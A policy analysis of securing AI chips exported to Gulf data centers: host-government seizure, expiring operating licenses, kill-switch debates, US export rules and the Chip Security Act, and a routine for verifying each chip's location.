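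False alarms would be a regular concern for the operator. If enclosures wrongly destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, a site with 100,000 chips would lose 100 healthy ones, in addition to the roughly 450 it might replace anyway. A less sensitive enclosure would destroy fewer chips by mistake but miss more attacks. Any enclosure would also have to let out the heat of a chip that runs at full power for months, and keep its sensors powered while the chip is in a crate or on a truck, when a thief is most likely to have it.

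Even a perfect enclosure would replace only part of what a guard does. It could keep a thief from copying the key, so a thief who took a chip out of Abu Dhabi could no longer leave a convincing substitute behind. The thief would still have a working chip, unless the design also disabled chips that stopped passing their location checks. Someone at the site would still have to notice that the chip was gone and stop the truck carrying it.

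## What remains if the host government seizes the data center?

A host government that seizes a data center can use the chips without moving them, so the chips can keep passing a location check long after the trusted operator has lost control.

Seizure differs from two other dangers of a foreign site. A missile can destroy the chips so that nobody can use them. The host state can also leave the operator in place and order it, perhaps secretly, to hand over data or run certain workloads. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) likewise separates the host state's legal powers and political leverage from the risk of physical attack.

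### From the first order to months of possession

Suppose the UAE fell out with the US government and decided to seize the example hall of 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi. It might start with a decree transferring the site to a state company. Custody is most useful at this stage, because Microsoft's lawyers would receive the order, its head office would hear within hours, and the US government would have some time to respond. Chip attestation and location verification would show nothing, since a decree doesn't change firmware or move chips.

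Armed entry would give less warning, though the operator would probably still learn of it from a guard or a camera feed. Until someone cut the network link, administrators in the United States could erase AI models and customer data, cancel passwords and shut down the servers. This would protect the information much better than the computing power, because the new occupants could wipe the servers, install their own software and use the GPUs. If Microsoft leased the building from Khazna, the people who run the power and cooling would already work for a company with Emirati state backing.

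With Microsoft's staff gone, the host government could decide whether the chips kept answering challenges. If it kept the network connected and didn't change the GPU firmware, every signature would be valid and every reply would arrive on time. A count of 98,900 responding chips the day before the seizure could be the same the day after.

A check that also covered the host computer might do better. In DCEA, the prototype that ties a server to its cloud company, wiping the servers would disable the signing key. That would alert the verifier but not stop anyone from using the GPUs.

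The occupants would more likely cut the link, if only to keep Microsoft's administrators out. All 100,000 chips would stop responding at once. Ordinary chip faults could not explain that, but a damaged cable could. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that cuts to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted roughly a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A few phone calls would probably establish the cause within a day. Again, the alarm would not stop the occupants from using the chips, because GPUs can train a model without an internet connection.

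After some months, any evidence the chips could still provide would lose its value. Without guards to stop it, a state laboratory could take as long as it needed to extract the device keys, and the state could then use copies of them to fake responses from chips it had sold. The verifier should therefore distrust every key in the data center from the day of the seizure. If Microsoft got the site back, someone would have to inspect the chips before the verifier trusted those keys again.

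Waiting for the chips to wear out would not help much, because at the Illinois center's replacement rate, the hall would lose only about 450 chips in the first year.

### Operating licenses that expire

A designer could limit the use of seized chips by making them depend on an operating license, a small digital file that expires unless someone renews it. When it expires, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. This license is separate from the export license. O'Gara and colleagues describe operating licenses as temporary passwords, each good for a set amount of computing, and suggest them for exports to countries where theft or diversion is a particular risk.

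Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that a chip designer could deliver in a firmware update. Each license names one chip, has its own number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. A regulator signs it. The chip then does the following:

1. It checks the regulator's signature and confirms that the license names this chip.
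2. It checks that the license number is higher than any it has already used, so that nobody can use a license twice.
3. It records the number in permanent memory and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It counts down as it works. At zero it stops and looks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

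The chip stops unless the regulator keeps renewing its license, an arrangement known as a dead man's switch. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects the alternative of sending an "off" signal because no such signal can reliably reach a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. With expiring licenses, occupants who disconnect the chip also cut off the renewals it needs to keep running.

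Suppose each of the 100,000 chips has a 30-day license and renews it only on the day it expires, with the expiry dates spread evenly over the month. The regulator stops renewing on the day of the seizure. About 3,333 chips then stop each day, half are off after 15 days, and the last ones stop on day 30. The average chip has 15 days left, which gives:

100,000 × 30/2 = 1.5 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. The same calculation for other cases gives:

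| License length | Chip-days left, expiry dates evenly spread | Chip-days left, all chips just renewed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 30 days | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| No license, four years of use left | 146 million | Not applicable |

*How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) gives AI chips a life of three to five years, with a midpoint of four. Over four years, 30-day licenses would limit the occupants to about 1% of the use they would get if the chips needed no license. 7-day licenses would limit them to about 0.24%.

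These figures assume that nobody has saved any licenses. If the hall had three spare 30-day licenses for each chip, the occupants would gain another 9 million chip-days. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing new ones. The figures also assume that the regulator stops renewing licenses as soon as the data center is seized. Each day of delay adds 100,000 chip-days.

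Microsoft's staff could reduce the total by switching off the power as they left. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power loses the unused part of its current license. If there were no spare licenses on site, the occupants could not run the chips.

Existing chips may not have enough memory for shorter licenses. Petrie's firmware version would ideally record used licenses in memory that nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of this memory. Over four years, a chip would use about 49 monthly licenses or 209 weekly ones. A chip without enough memory could instead send the regulator a fresh random number with each request, though this makes the system more complicated.

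### Could a government bypass the license?

The small numbers in the table hold only if nobody can bypass the license. If the state's engineers found a bypass after six months and could apply it to every chip at once, they would still have three and a half years of use left, or about 128 million chip-days. The license would have prevented less than an eighth of the total use.

Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but argues that they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This argument is good against a smuggler but weaker against a government that has its own laboratories and no guards to avoid. At TEE.fail's speed of 15 minutes per chip, 50 technicians working 500 hours each could attack 100,000 chips.

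Exploiting a firmware flaw could be faster still. The chip accepts any firmware that carries the designer's signature and is no older than a minimum version stored on the chip. One flawed release could therefore unlock every chip whose minimum version still allows it, and the occupants would not install the fix.

Petrie's 2025 design is meant to withstand stronger attackers. It scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block checks its own license and performs an essential part of the chip's normal work, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. In the main version, the blocks hold only the regulator's public key, so they contain no secret to steal. Ten thousand blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an H100's area.

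Even this design is mainly meant to counter a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that openly works on chips in its possession as a more ambitious case. The blocks also have to be built into a chip from the start, so they couldn't be added to the GPUs already in the Gulf. Petrie thought in 2024 that within about a year the firmware version could reach chips already sold, but chip designers would have to be willing to build it.

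### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia publicly opposes kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a bill to require location verification, quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The group replies that the bill rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, and that a chip with ping-based location verification would keep working normally even if someone moved it. This is a fair defense of location checks, but it also means they could not stop a seized chip from working. An expiring license could, but it is a kill switch in the ordinary sense.

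The risk of sabotage is a serious objection. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could disable the chips for good. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each license. These precautions would make an attack much harder, but the licensing service would still be an attractive target because an enemy could shut down data centers in many countries by taking it offline for long enough.

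Requiring several signatures could also reassure the host state, depending on who signs. If the United States and the UAE both had to sign, either could shut down the hall by refusing. If one signature were enough, the UAE could renew the licenses itself after a seizure. It might be better to require two of three signatures, with a third country holding the third key. The UAE then could not keep seized chips running by itself, nor could the United States shut down the hall by itself over a trade dispute. Both governments would have to trust the third country, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

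Outages are more likely than sabotage. If chips renewed only on the day of expiry, a one-day failure of the licensing service would stop about 3,333 chips with 30-day licenses or about 14,300 with 7-day licenses. If they renewed halfway through each license, the service could fail for 15 days or 3.5 days, respectively, without stopping any chips. But the host government could then use the chips for longer after a seizure, raising total use from 1.5 million to 2.25 million chip-days with 30-day licenses and from 350,000 to 525,000 with 7-day licenses. For longer emergencies, Petrie suggests sending licenses by satellite or carrying them to the site on a storage device.

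The feature that lets departing staff disable the chips would also disable them after an ordinary blackout. When a strike set fire to an Amazon data center in the UAE in March 2026, the fire department cut the power and Amazon had to wait for permission to restore it, according to 404 Media. Any surviving chips that required operating licenses would then have needed new licenses, possibly sent over a damaged network. Keeping spare licenses on site would solve that problem, but a government that seized the data center could use them too.

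Customers might also refuse to depend on computers that a foreign government can turn off. Aarne and Petrie warn that flaws in a licensing mechanism could let one bloc of countries restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. They propose that rival blocs review the design together and justify each choice, or that each bloc supply its own security processor, with the device locking if the two processors disagree. O'Gara and colleagues' option of reducing capacity would limit the damage from a mistake, since a hospital's software, for example, might still run, though slowly.

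Supporters can also argue that a buyer may prefer a chip with an expiring license to no chip. Petrie suggests that Nvidia might accept the mechanism if it allowed sales that export rules would otherwise forbid. This argument is now much weaker in the UAE, where the government and approved companies no longer need export licenses for advanced chips. Buyers elsewhere could turn to China. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said in 2025 that Chinese companies could not supply anything close to the quantities that the United States had promised, but their capacity may grow.

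Expiring licenses make the most sense for very large data halls in countries where seizure is plausible, because the state would gain the most from seizing them and a few big operators could manage the renewals. For a small company with a few hundred GPUs, the risk of an outage probably matters more.

### How likely is a seizure?

Analysts take seizure seriously but do not consider it the most likely problem. Just Security suggests that Gulf states might try to seize the chips if they thought Washington had broken its side of the deal, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it. They could also take milder steps, such as freezing payments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think nationalizing existing data centers and combining them for one huge project would not be straightforward, and recommend dividing the chips among several companies to make this harder.

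The same authors consider the threat to cut off future chips the strongest American tool, because chips need replacing every few years. A government that hoped to stay at the forefront of AI would lose a great deal by seizing one generation of hardware. The threat is weaker against a government that needs a year of computing power in an emergency and is not thinking about the next purchase.

Seizure is the extreme form of a more ordinary risk. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state may change its tax, energy, data or security rules once the money is spent and the data center can't be moved. A government could get much of what it wanted without seizing the data center, by allowing it electricity only in exchange for a share of the computing power.

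Promises from the host state help to some extent. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want legal guarantees from the government as well as the company. According to CSIS, Emirati and Saudi proposals for "digital embassies" would go further by letting foreign governments and firms keep control of their data and systems under their own national laws. But someone has to enforce these promises. Covington (2025), another law firm, advises US investors in Gulf data centers to consider state immunity and whether local courts would enforce an arbitration award. Even a successful claim would normally bring compensation, which might cover Microsoft's losses but leave the chips with the government that seized them. Export controls are supposed to prevent that outcome.

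Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, is a limited comparison. The Dutch government intervened in the company in 2025, and court-appointed officials now oversee it. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that these officials planned to gauge investors' interest in buying a stake. In November 2026, an Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China.

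A Chinese court had already sided with Wingtech on assets within its reach. It ordered a freeze on about 2.14 billion yuan in assets and froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*.

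The case shows that control of a company can change, or split between countries, while its factories keep running. It also suggests that an American court order might achieve little against a data center in Abu Dhabi. But the dispute was over the ownership and management of a manufacturer, and it took place largely in the courts. No government took a data center by force to use its computers, so we can't use the case to estimate how often that might happen.

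The 2026 war with Iran produced much better evidence about destruction. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers. AWS said that two in the UAE were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later, AWS announced it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. The article also reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that AWS was working on replacing the damaged equipment. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) adds that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened the Stargate UAE campus, a planned AI complex in Abu Dhabi.

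In these attacks, a foreign enemy damaged the sites, and the host governments did not seize them. To a verifier, though, destroyed and seized chips look the same at first because both stop responding. An operator or local official could also use a strike as cover to sell working chips by listing them as destroyed. After an attack, inspectors should therefore match the wreckage to the chip registry, and the verifier should treat chips that nobody can find as missing rather than destroyed.

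Quiet legal compulsion may be the hardest of the three dangers to detect. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) quotes Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at Australia's signals intelligence agency. His team imagined having the power to direct a 5G equipment supplier, as China's 2017 intelligence law allows. They concluded that they could do a great deal, that "no one would know", and that they could plausibly deny it if anyone found out.

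A host state with similar powers could order Microsoft's local staff to copy a customer's data or run a job for its security services, and forbid them to tell head office. The guards would still be in place and the chips would still pass every location and firmware check, so the regulator would have no reason to withhold the next operating license. Microsoft could make such orders harder to carry out by keeping the most powerful administrator accounts outside the country and requiring approval from outside the country for unusual access. Local staff would then have to ask head office for help, and the request might reveal the order.

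## Do current rules and proposals require both safeguards?

US export rules at the end of 2026 rely almost entirely on custody, and sometimes on little more than the address of a company's headquarters. Congress is close to passing a bill that would add chip evidence, but the bill's latest public text lists it as only one of several options. Another is a written assurance from the American company that runs the data center, so an operator could comply without providing any evidence from its chips.

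### Approved data centers, 2024 to 2025

The Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in 2024 for pre-approved sites, relies only on operator custody, because the operator writes the inventory logs and the twice-yearly reports.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security made a more ambitious attempt. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or "AI Diffusion Rule", set out new controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed AI models. It would have required licenses worldwide, with terms that varied by country group. It also split the data center approval program into a Universal route, for companies building in many countries, and a National route, for companies building in one. The National route combined vetting of the operator with proof that the chips had not left the country.

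That makes it the only US rule so far to pair custody with evidence of location. The pairing was looser than is usual for this subject, because evidence that chips are still in a country can also come from an inspector. It is unknown whether BIS would have required signed and timed replies from the chips, since it never had to decide.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that companies then spent a year and a half unsure which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, before anyone had found out whether operators could supply the proof or whether BIS could check it.

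### The rules in force

Since July 2026, approved recipients have no longer needed a license to take chips into the UAE. Approval is a judgment about a company, so this arrangement relies on operator custody. License conditions are a convenient way for BIS to require more, such as a deadline for each chip's first signed reply. Without a license, BIS would have to put such requirements in the terms of the approval or in a separate agreement.

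In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended license requirements to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that made this change, exempts recipients with a US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, "provided certain reporting requirements are met".

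Neither the rule's own summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes a location check, a signed reply or any other evidence from the chips.

The exclusion is also weaker than real operator custody, which depends on who can open the racks and who holds the administrator's password. The exclusion depends on where the recipient has its headquarters. If Microsoft and a Malaysian cloud company rented neighboring halls from the same landlord in Johor, the Malaysian company's chips would need a license and Microsoft's would not, even though the landlord's technicians might have access to both. A two-year-old neocloud based in Texas would apparently get the same treatment as Microsoft.

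BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data center in Singapore could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them. The rule's other main provision requires a license for chips going to data centers that serve such customers, but only above a threshold.

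The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. If the example hall in Abu Dhabi held 100,000 H100s, renting out less than 1% of them could trigger the requirement.

An operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold after the shipment also needs a license. Operators that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to suggest products and posts, are exempt.

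All of this depends on custody evidence. BIS expects data centers to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including the customers' direct and indirect owners. To use the recommender exception, an operator also has to know what its customer is running, and chip attestation doesn't provide that information.

Even a diligent operator sees only its own customers, and the threshold applies to one data center or to a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total. If it were each operator's only such customer, apparently none of the ten would need a license.

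### How the Chip Security Act made chip evidence optional

The Chip Security Act began in 2025 as a bill about location. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated July 15, shows the older wording alongside proposed changes. The older wording gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported chips be "outfitted with" security mechanisms. The revision allowed a year and changed the phrase to "secured by", which can also describe protection by a guard or a locked door rather than only something built into or installed on the chip.

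The July draft also gave examples of acceptable mechanisms. Ping-based location verification was one, and "periodic certifications by a U.S.-headquartered entity" was another.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version 42–0 on March 26, 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes the mechanisms in that version as "potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers". On June 28, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defense bill. The amendment gives four options:

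1. Periodic audits or inventories at the site approved for the chips.
2. Periodic statements that all the chips "are accounted for", from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable.
3. Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server.
4. Other mechanisms, "or combinations of mechanisms", that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

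The options are joined by "or", so a company's statement can be enough. The amendment calls these statements "attestations" even though no chip signs them, which could mislead anyone used to the technical meaning.

Commerce can accept an American company's statement only under conditions stricter than the headquarters test in the November rule. The company must maintain "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips, and the amendment extends this to their operation, repair and disposal. The July 2025 draft covered only control and operation. Adding repair matters because someone could copy device keys during outside repairs. Microsoft might find this requirement harder to meet in a hall leased from Khazna than in a building it owns.

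Commerce must determine that the company "verifiably certifies" its control, and the value of this custody option depends on how that phrase is read. If a signed letter from a senior executive is enough, Commerce will be relying on the party it is supposed to check. If the company must support the letter with evidence that an outsider can test, signed replies from the chips would be an obvious choice, and the option would come close to requiring both safeguards. The Congressional Budget Office used the phrase "legal attestations" for the March version, which suggests that a letter would be enough.

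The third kind of certifier, an entity that Commerce considers reliable, need not be American, so G42 might qualify. But the conditions about control mention only the US-headquartered company and its subsidiaries. The amendment could mean either that G42 may vouch only for chips an American company controls or that G42 would face no such conditions. Commerce would have to settle this in its regulations.

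### What Commerce could still require

The amendment doesn't require both safeguards, but it would let Commerce require them. The Secretary could vary requirements by region and company according to the risk of diversion, and could combine mechanisms. For instance, Commerce might accept a certification from Microsoft in the UAE but require a neocloud in Johor to provide timed replies and accept inspections as well.

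The amendment would also let the Secretary "maintain a record" of exported chips, with their locations and current users, and require companies to supply the information. This would amount to a chip registry, but the amendment doesn't oblige the Secretary to create one.

Commerce's inclusion of a reporting duty has become optional as well. The July 2025 draft would have required license holders to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with. Under the June 2026 amendment, the final regulations "may include" a duty to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. If Commerce imposed this duty, it would be more useful than the old one because it could cover a chip that stopped replying, even if no credible information about it ever turned up.

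The purpose has narrowed too. The 2025 draft's open-ended option covered mechanisms that could achieve "geolocation verification", while the 2026 version's mechanism is meant to determine whether chips have gone to destinations of concern, meaning arms-embargoed countries and any others the Secretary adds. Ping-based checks suit that purpose well in the Gulf. A transfer from an American company's hall in Abu Dhabi to a local firm's hall in Dubai could violate an export authorization without defeating the mechanism's purpose.

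The requirement would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not seem to cover chips already installed abroad unless they were moved, although the Secretary could still verify their ownership and location.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, by contrast, criticizes the March text for requiring too little. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the main complaints are easy to confirm from the wording. The text makes inspections optional and describes them only as "periodic", which allows surprise visits but doesn't require them.

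Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the June version became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have until late December 2027 to issue its final regulations. It would report on possible improvements a year later and could then take two more years, until the end of 2030, to require them. By then, some of the chips now in the UAE will be near the end of their useful lives.

These dates are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. But the June text would also let Commerce do less than the March text would have. The March text called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June text calls for it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that Commerce itself would send to Congress. If Commerce recommended company statements as verification, it would not have to require anything stronger.

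The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees under the March version to write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The listed duties don't include inspecting data centers or running landmark servers, so companies or private verifiers would presumably do most of the checking.

### Where the bill stands

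The House passed its version of the defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Negotiators then had to decide which chip measures to include in the final package. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported in November that lawmakers and advocates thought passage had become more likely because of allegations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

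On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defense bill. The three are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, negotiators were close to releasing the defense bill's final text.

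Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If that is accurate, the negotiated text still allows a choice between chip evidence and custody. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it can drop individual measures before passage. In 2025 it removed another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

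The table sorts the rules and the bill by the safeguards they require. It includes Nvidia's policy on its Fleet Intelligence software because no US rule relies on chip evidence alone.

| Measure | What it requires | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Validated End User program (2024) | Security standards, inventory logs and two reports a year | Custody only |
| AI Diffusion Rule, National route (2025) | A vetted operator and proof that chips stayed in the country | Both, though BIS never enforced it |
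| UAE license change (July 2026) | An approved recipient | Custody only |
| BIS rule for five countries (November 2026) | A license, or a US headquarters and "certain reporting requirements" | Custody only, in a weak form |
| BIS rule on remote access (November 2026) | "Robust due diligence" on customers, and a license above the threshold | Custody only |
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Audits, company statements, ping-based checks "or" other mechanisms | Either one |
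| Nvidia's policy for neoclouds outside the US (November 2026) | Fleet Intelligence software | Chip evidence only, and not a law |

Together, the BIS rule and Nvidia's policy let an operator's nationality substitute for evidence from its chips. A Malaysian neocloud in Johor will need both a license and Nvidia's software, while an American company there will need neither. BIS will therefore have less independent evidence about the American company's data hall.

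### The case for accepting custody alone

The usual argument for letting American operators certify their own chips is that they have the most to lose. They also have their own reasons to keep track of expensive equipment. If Commerce has limited staff, it makes sense for them to focus on unknown companies in risky places.

This argument is weaker for small companies and local managers, but any American company that can show secure control may use the option. A Super Micro co-founder's alleged role in smuggling servers is another reason not to treat an American headquarters as proof of good behavior.

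Chip companies have opposed the bill on broader grounds. Rehman guesses that pressure from the industry, mainly from its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, led to the longer deadlines. The amendment does contain several concessions that chip designers would want. It would have Commerce study whether stronger mechanisms would slow the chips down or create new vulnerabilities. It would also let Commerce waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, and it states that it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

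The worry about vulnerabilities is reasonable, because software that reports on every GPU in a data center would be a useful target for a hacker. The risk depends on the design. A function that accepts remote commands to disable a chip would be dangerous if an attacker gained control of it, while one that only signs a reply to a random number would be much less useful to them. Nvidia's chips already produce signed attestations, so the added risk would come mostly from the software that collects and sends them.

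Nvidia's position has been less consistent than its slogan against backdoors suggests. According to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 MIT Technology Review report, the company had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Eighteen days after that summary appeared, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would become mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States.

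The private assessment that tracking is "doable" is evidence against any claim that it is impossible, especially because Nvidia had a commercial reason to say the opposite. But it doesn't show how well tracking would work against an operator trying to defeat it, since "doable" could describe a system of timed, signed replies or one in which customers type in their own coordinates.

### The case for chip evidence on every export

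Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills. Faisal quotes her as saying that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The June text would not guarantee that, because a company could satisfy it with a statement, and the company would then be the only source of information about a chip's country.

The best reason to include American companies is that an exemption would give smugglers a good reason to set up or buy a company in Delaware, since a US headquarters would be enough to avoid both licenses and chip checks. Scott, who usually has little in common with Warren, raised the same doubt when Huang testified on December 3, asking whether "supposedly American companies" could have such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's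 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Much of that hearing concerned Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) puts its contracts at $13.3 billion. The November rule would now require a license for advanced chips going to a buyer like Megaspeed. The case therefore supports closer scrutiny of foreign neoclouds, but we can learn little from it about whether Microsoft or Amazon also needs to be checked.

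A universal requirement that covered only location would have its own weakness. Someone would still have to guard the device keys and, as critics such as Tech Policy Press stress, find out who is renting the chips. Requiring chip evidence everywhere would therefore be a reason to keep the custody requirements.

### Trading easier exports for both safeguards

Congress could also reward operators that accept both safeguards by letting them get chips faster, or in countries where they would otherwise struggle to get a license. This idea appears in the opening statement of the July 2025 draft, which refers to "opening the door for more international partners to receive streamlined and larger shipments". The draft also raises the possibility of faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce would recommend changes to export controls to allow more flexibility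 about where chips with security mechanisms can be sent.

Neither text guarantees an exporter anything, but the approach has a practical advantage over a plain mandate. An operator that wants a license has a reason to make the checks work, repair broken connections quickly and explain missing chips before anyone asks, whereas a mandate gives it a reason to do only the minimum. The approach would also give foreign companies a way to earn trust without moving their headquarters. The Malaysian neocloud in Johor could put an approved American operator in charge of its hall, let an outside verifier challenge its chips, and get the same treatment as Microsoft.

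Easier exports could put more chips abroad based on checks that nobody has tested against a determined cheat. If Commerce approved a site for 100,000 chips instead of 20,000 because of its timed replies, and those replies were easy to fake, the United States would be worse off than if it had never offered easier exports. Commerce should therefore ease exports in stages, after surprise inspections have confirmed what the chips and the operator report.

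To strike a bargain, BIS also needs something to offer, and it has already allowed license-free imports by approved recipients in the UAE and by American companies in the five countries covered by the November rule. It could still make the concession to American companies conditional on chip evidence by requiring the exporter's reports to include the result of an independent count. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027.

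## How would the two safeguards run together, and what would they cost?

Running both safeguards at the example hall in Abu Dhabi would mean tracking each of its 100,000 chips from the factory until it is destroyed. No US rule sets out a routine for this. The routine in the table combines proposals from Avellar and Grunewald and from CSET with the later IAPS design, with Microsoft as the operator.

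| Stage | Who does it | What the operator must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, before shipping | Nvidia supplies each chip's serial number and certificate, and BIS records the operator and the approved site | Entries in the chip registry |
| Delivery | A trusted shipper carries the chips and the operator checks them in | The shipper's tracking records |
| First challenge, at installation | The operator connects the chips and the verifier challenges them | The random number, the clock and the landmark server |
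| Repeated checks | The verifier | The timing and the list of chips |
| Monthly reconciliation | The operator submits its inventory and the verifier compares it with the replies | The comparison |
| Repairs and moves | The operator reports them and the verifier updates the registry | Approval of the change |
| Alarms | The verifier repeats the check, then questions the operator | The decision to close an alarm |
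| Inspection | BIS or an accredited auditor | The date, the sample and the choice of auditor |
| Disposal | Nvidia takes the chip back, or a witness watches its destruction | Confirmation that the chip is gone |

The operator does much of the work, since its staff have to install, connect and repair the chips anyway. But it doesn't decide when to run checks, which chips to check or whether a chip has passed.

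Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the landmark servers. CSET prefers an independent third party, which would also run the servers that collect the results. CSET's arrangement suits this hall better, because otherwise Nvidia would be reporting on one of its largest customers.

### From installation to disposal

A data center's firewall normally blocks pings from outside, so IAPS expects chip owners to configure their networks to let the checks through. Microsoft's engineers would allow traffic to and from a few landmark servers, and the verifier would record each chip's fastest reply over the first few days to compare with later replies.

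After that, the verifier challenges every chip at unannounced times, perhaps once a day, and compares the results with Microsoft's inventory once a month. Suppose, as before, that 98,900 chips respond and 1,100 do not. Of the chips that didn't respond, the inventory lists 650 as faulty, 300 as spares in crates and 120 as returned to Nvidia. It lists the other 30 as installed and working, so the verifier asks about those first. It then asks Nvidia about the 120 returns and learns that only 112 have arrived. That leaves 38 chips unexplained, few enough for an inspector to look for in a day or two. The verifier still has only Microsoft's word for the 950 faulty and spare chips until someone examines a sample of them.

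Microsoft should hand over its inventory before it learns which chips the verifier counted as missing, because a dishonest manager who saw the results first could edit the records to match them.

The operator needs to report a repair or move before the chip leaves the hall. If Microsoft wants to send 800 chips to another approved site, the verifier changes their approved location and sets a date by which they must respond from the new site. IAPS also wants owners to report resales and decommissioning.

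A single late reply shouldn't trigger an inspection. IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. The verifier can also trace the messages' route and ask the internet provider about it. The pattern of late or missing replies also helps identify the cause. If replies from the whole hall slow down on the same afternoon, someone has probably rerouted a cable, whereas eight chips in one server that stop replying suggest a fault or a theft.

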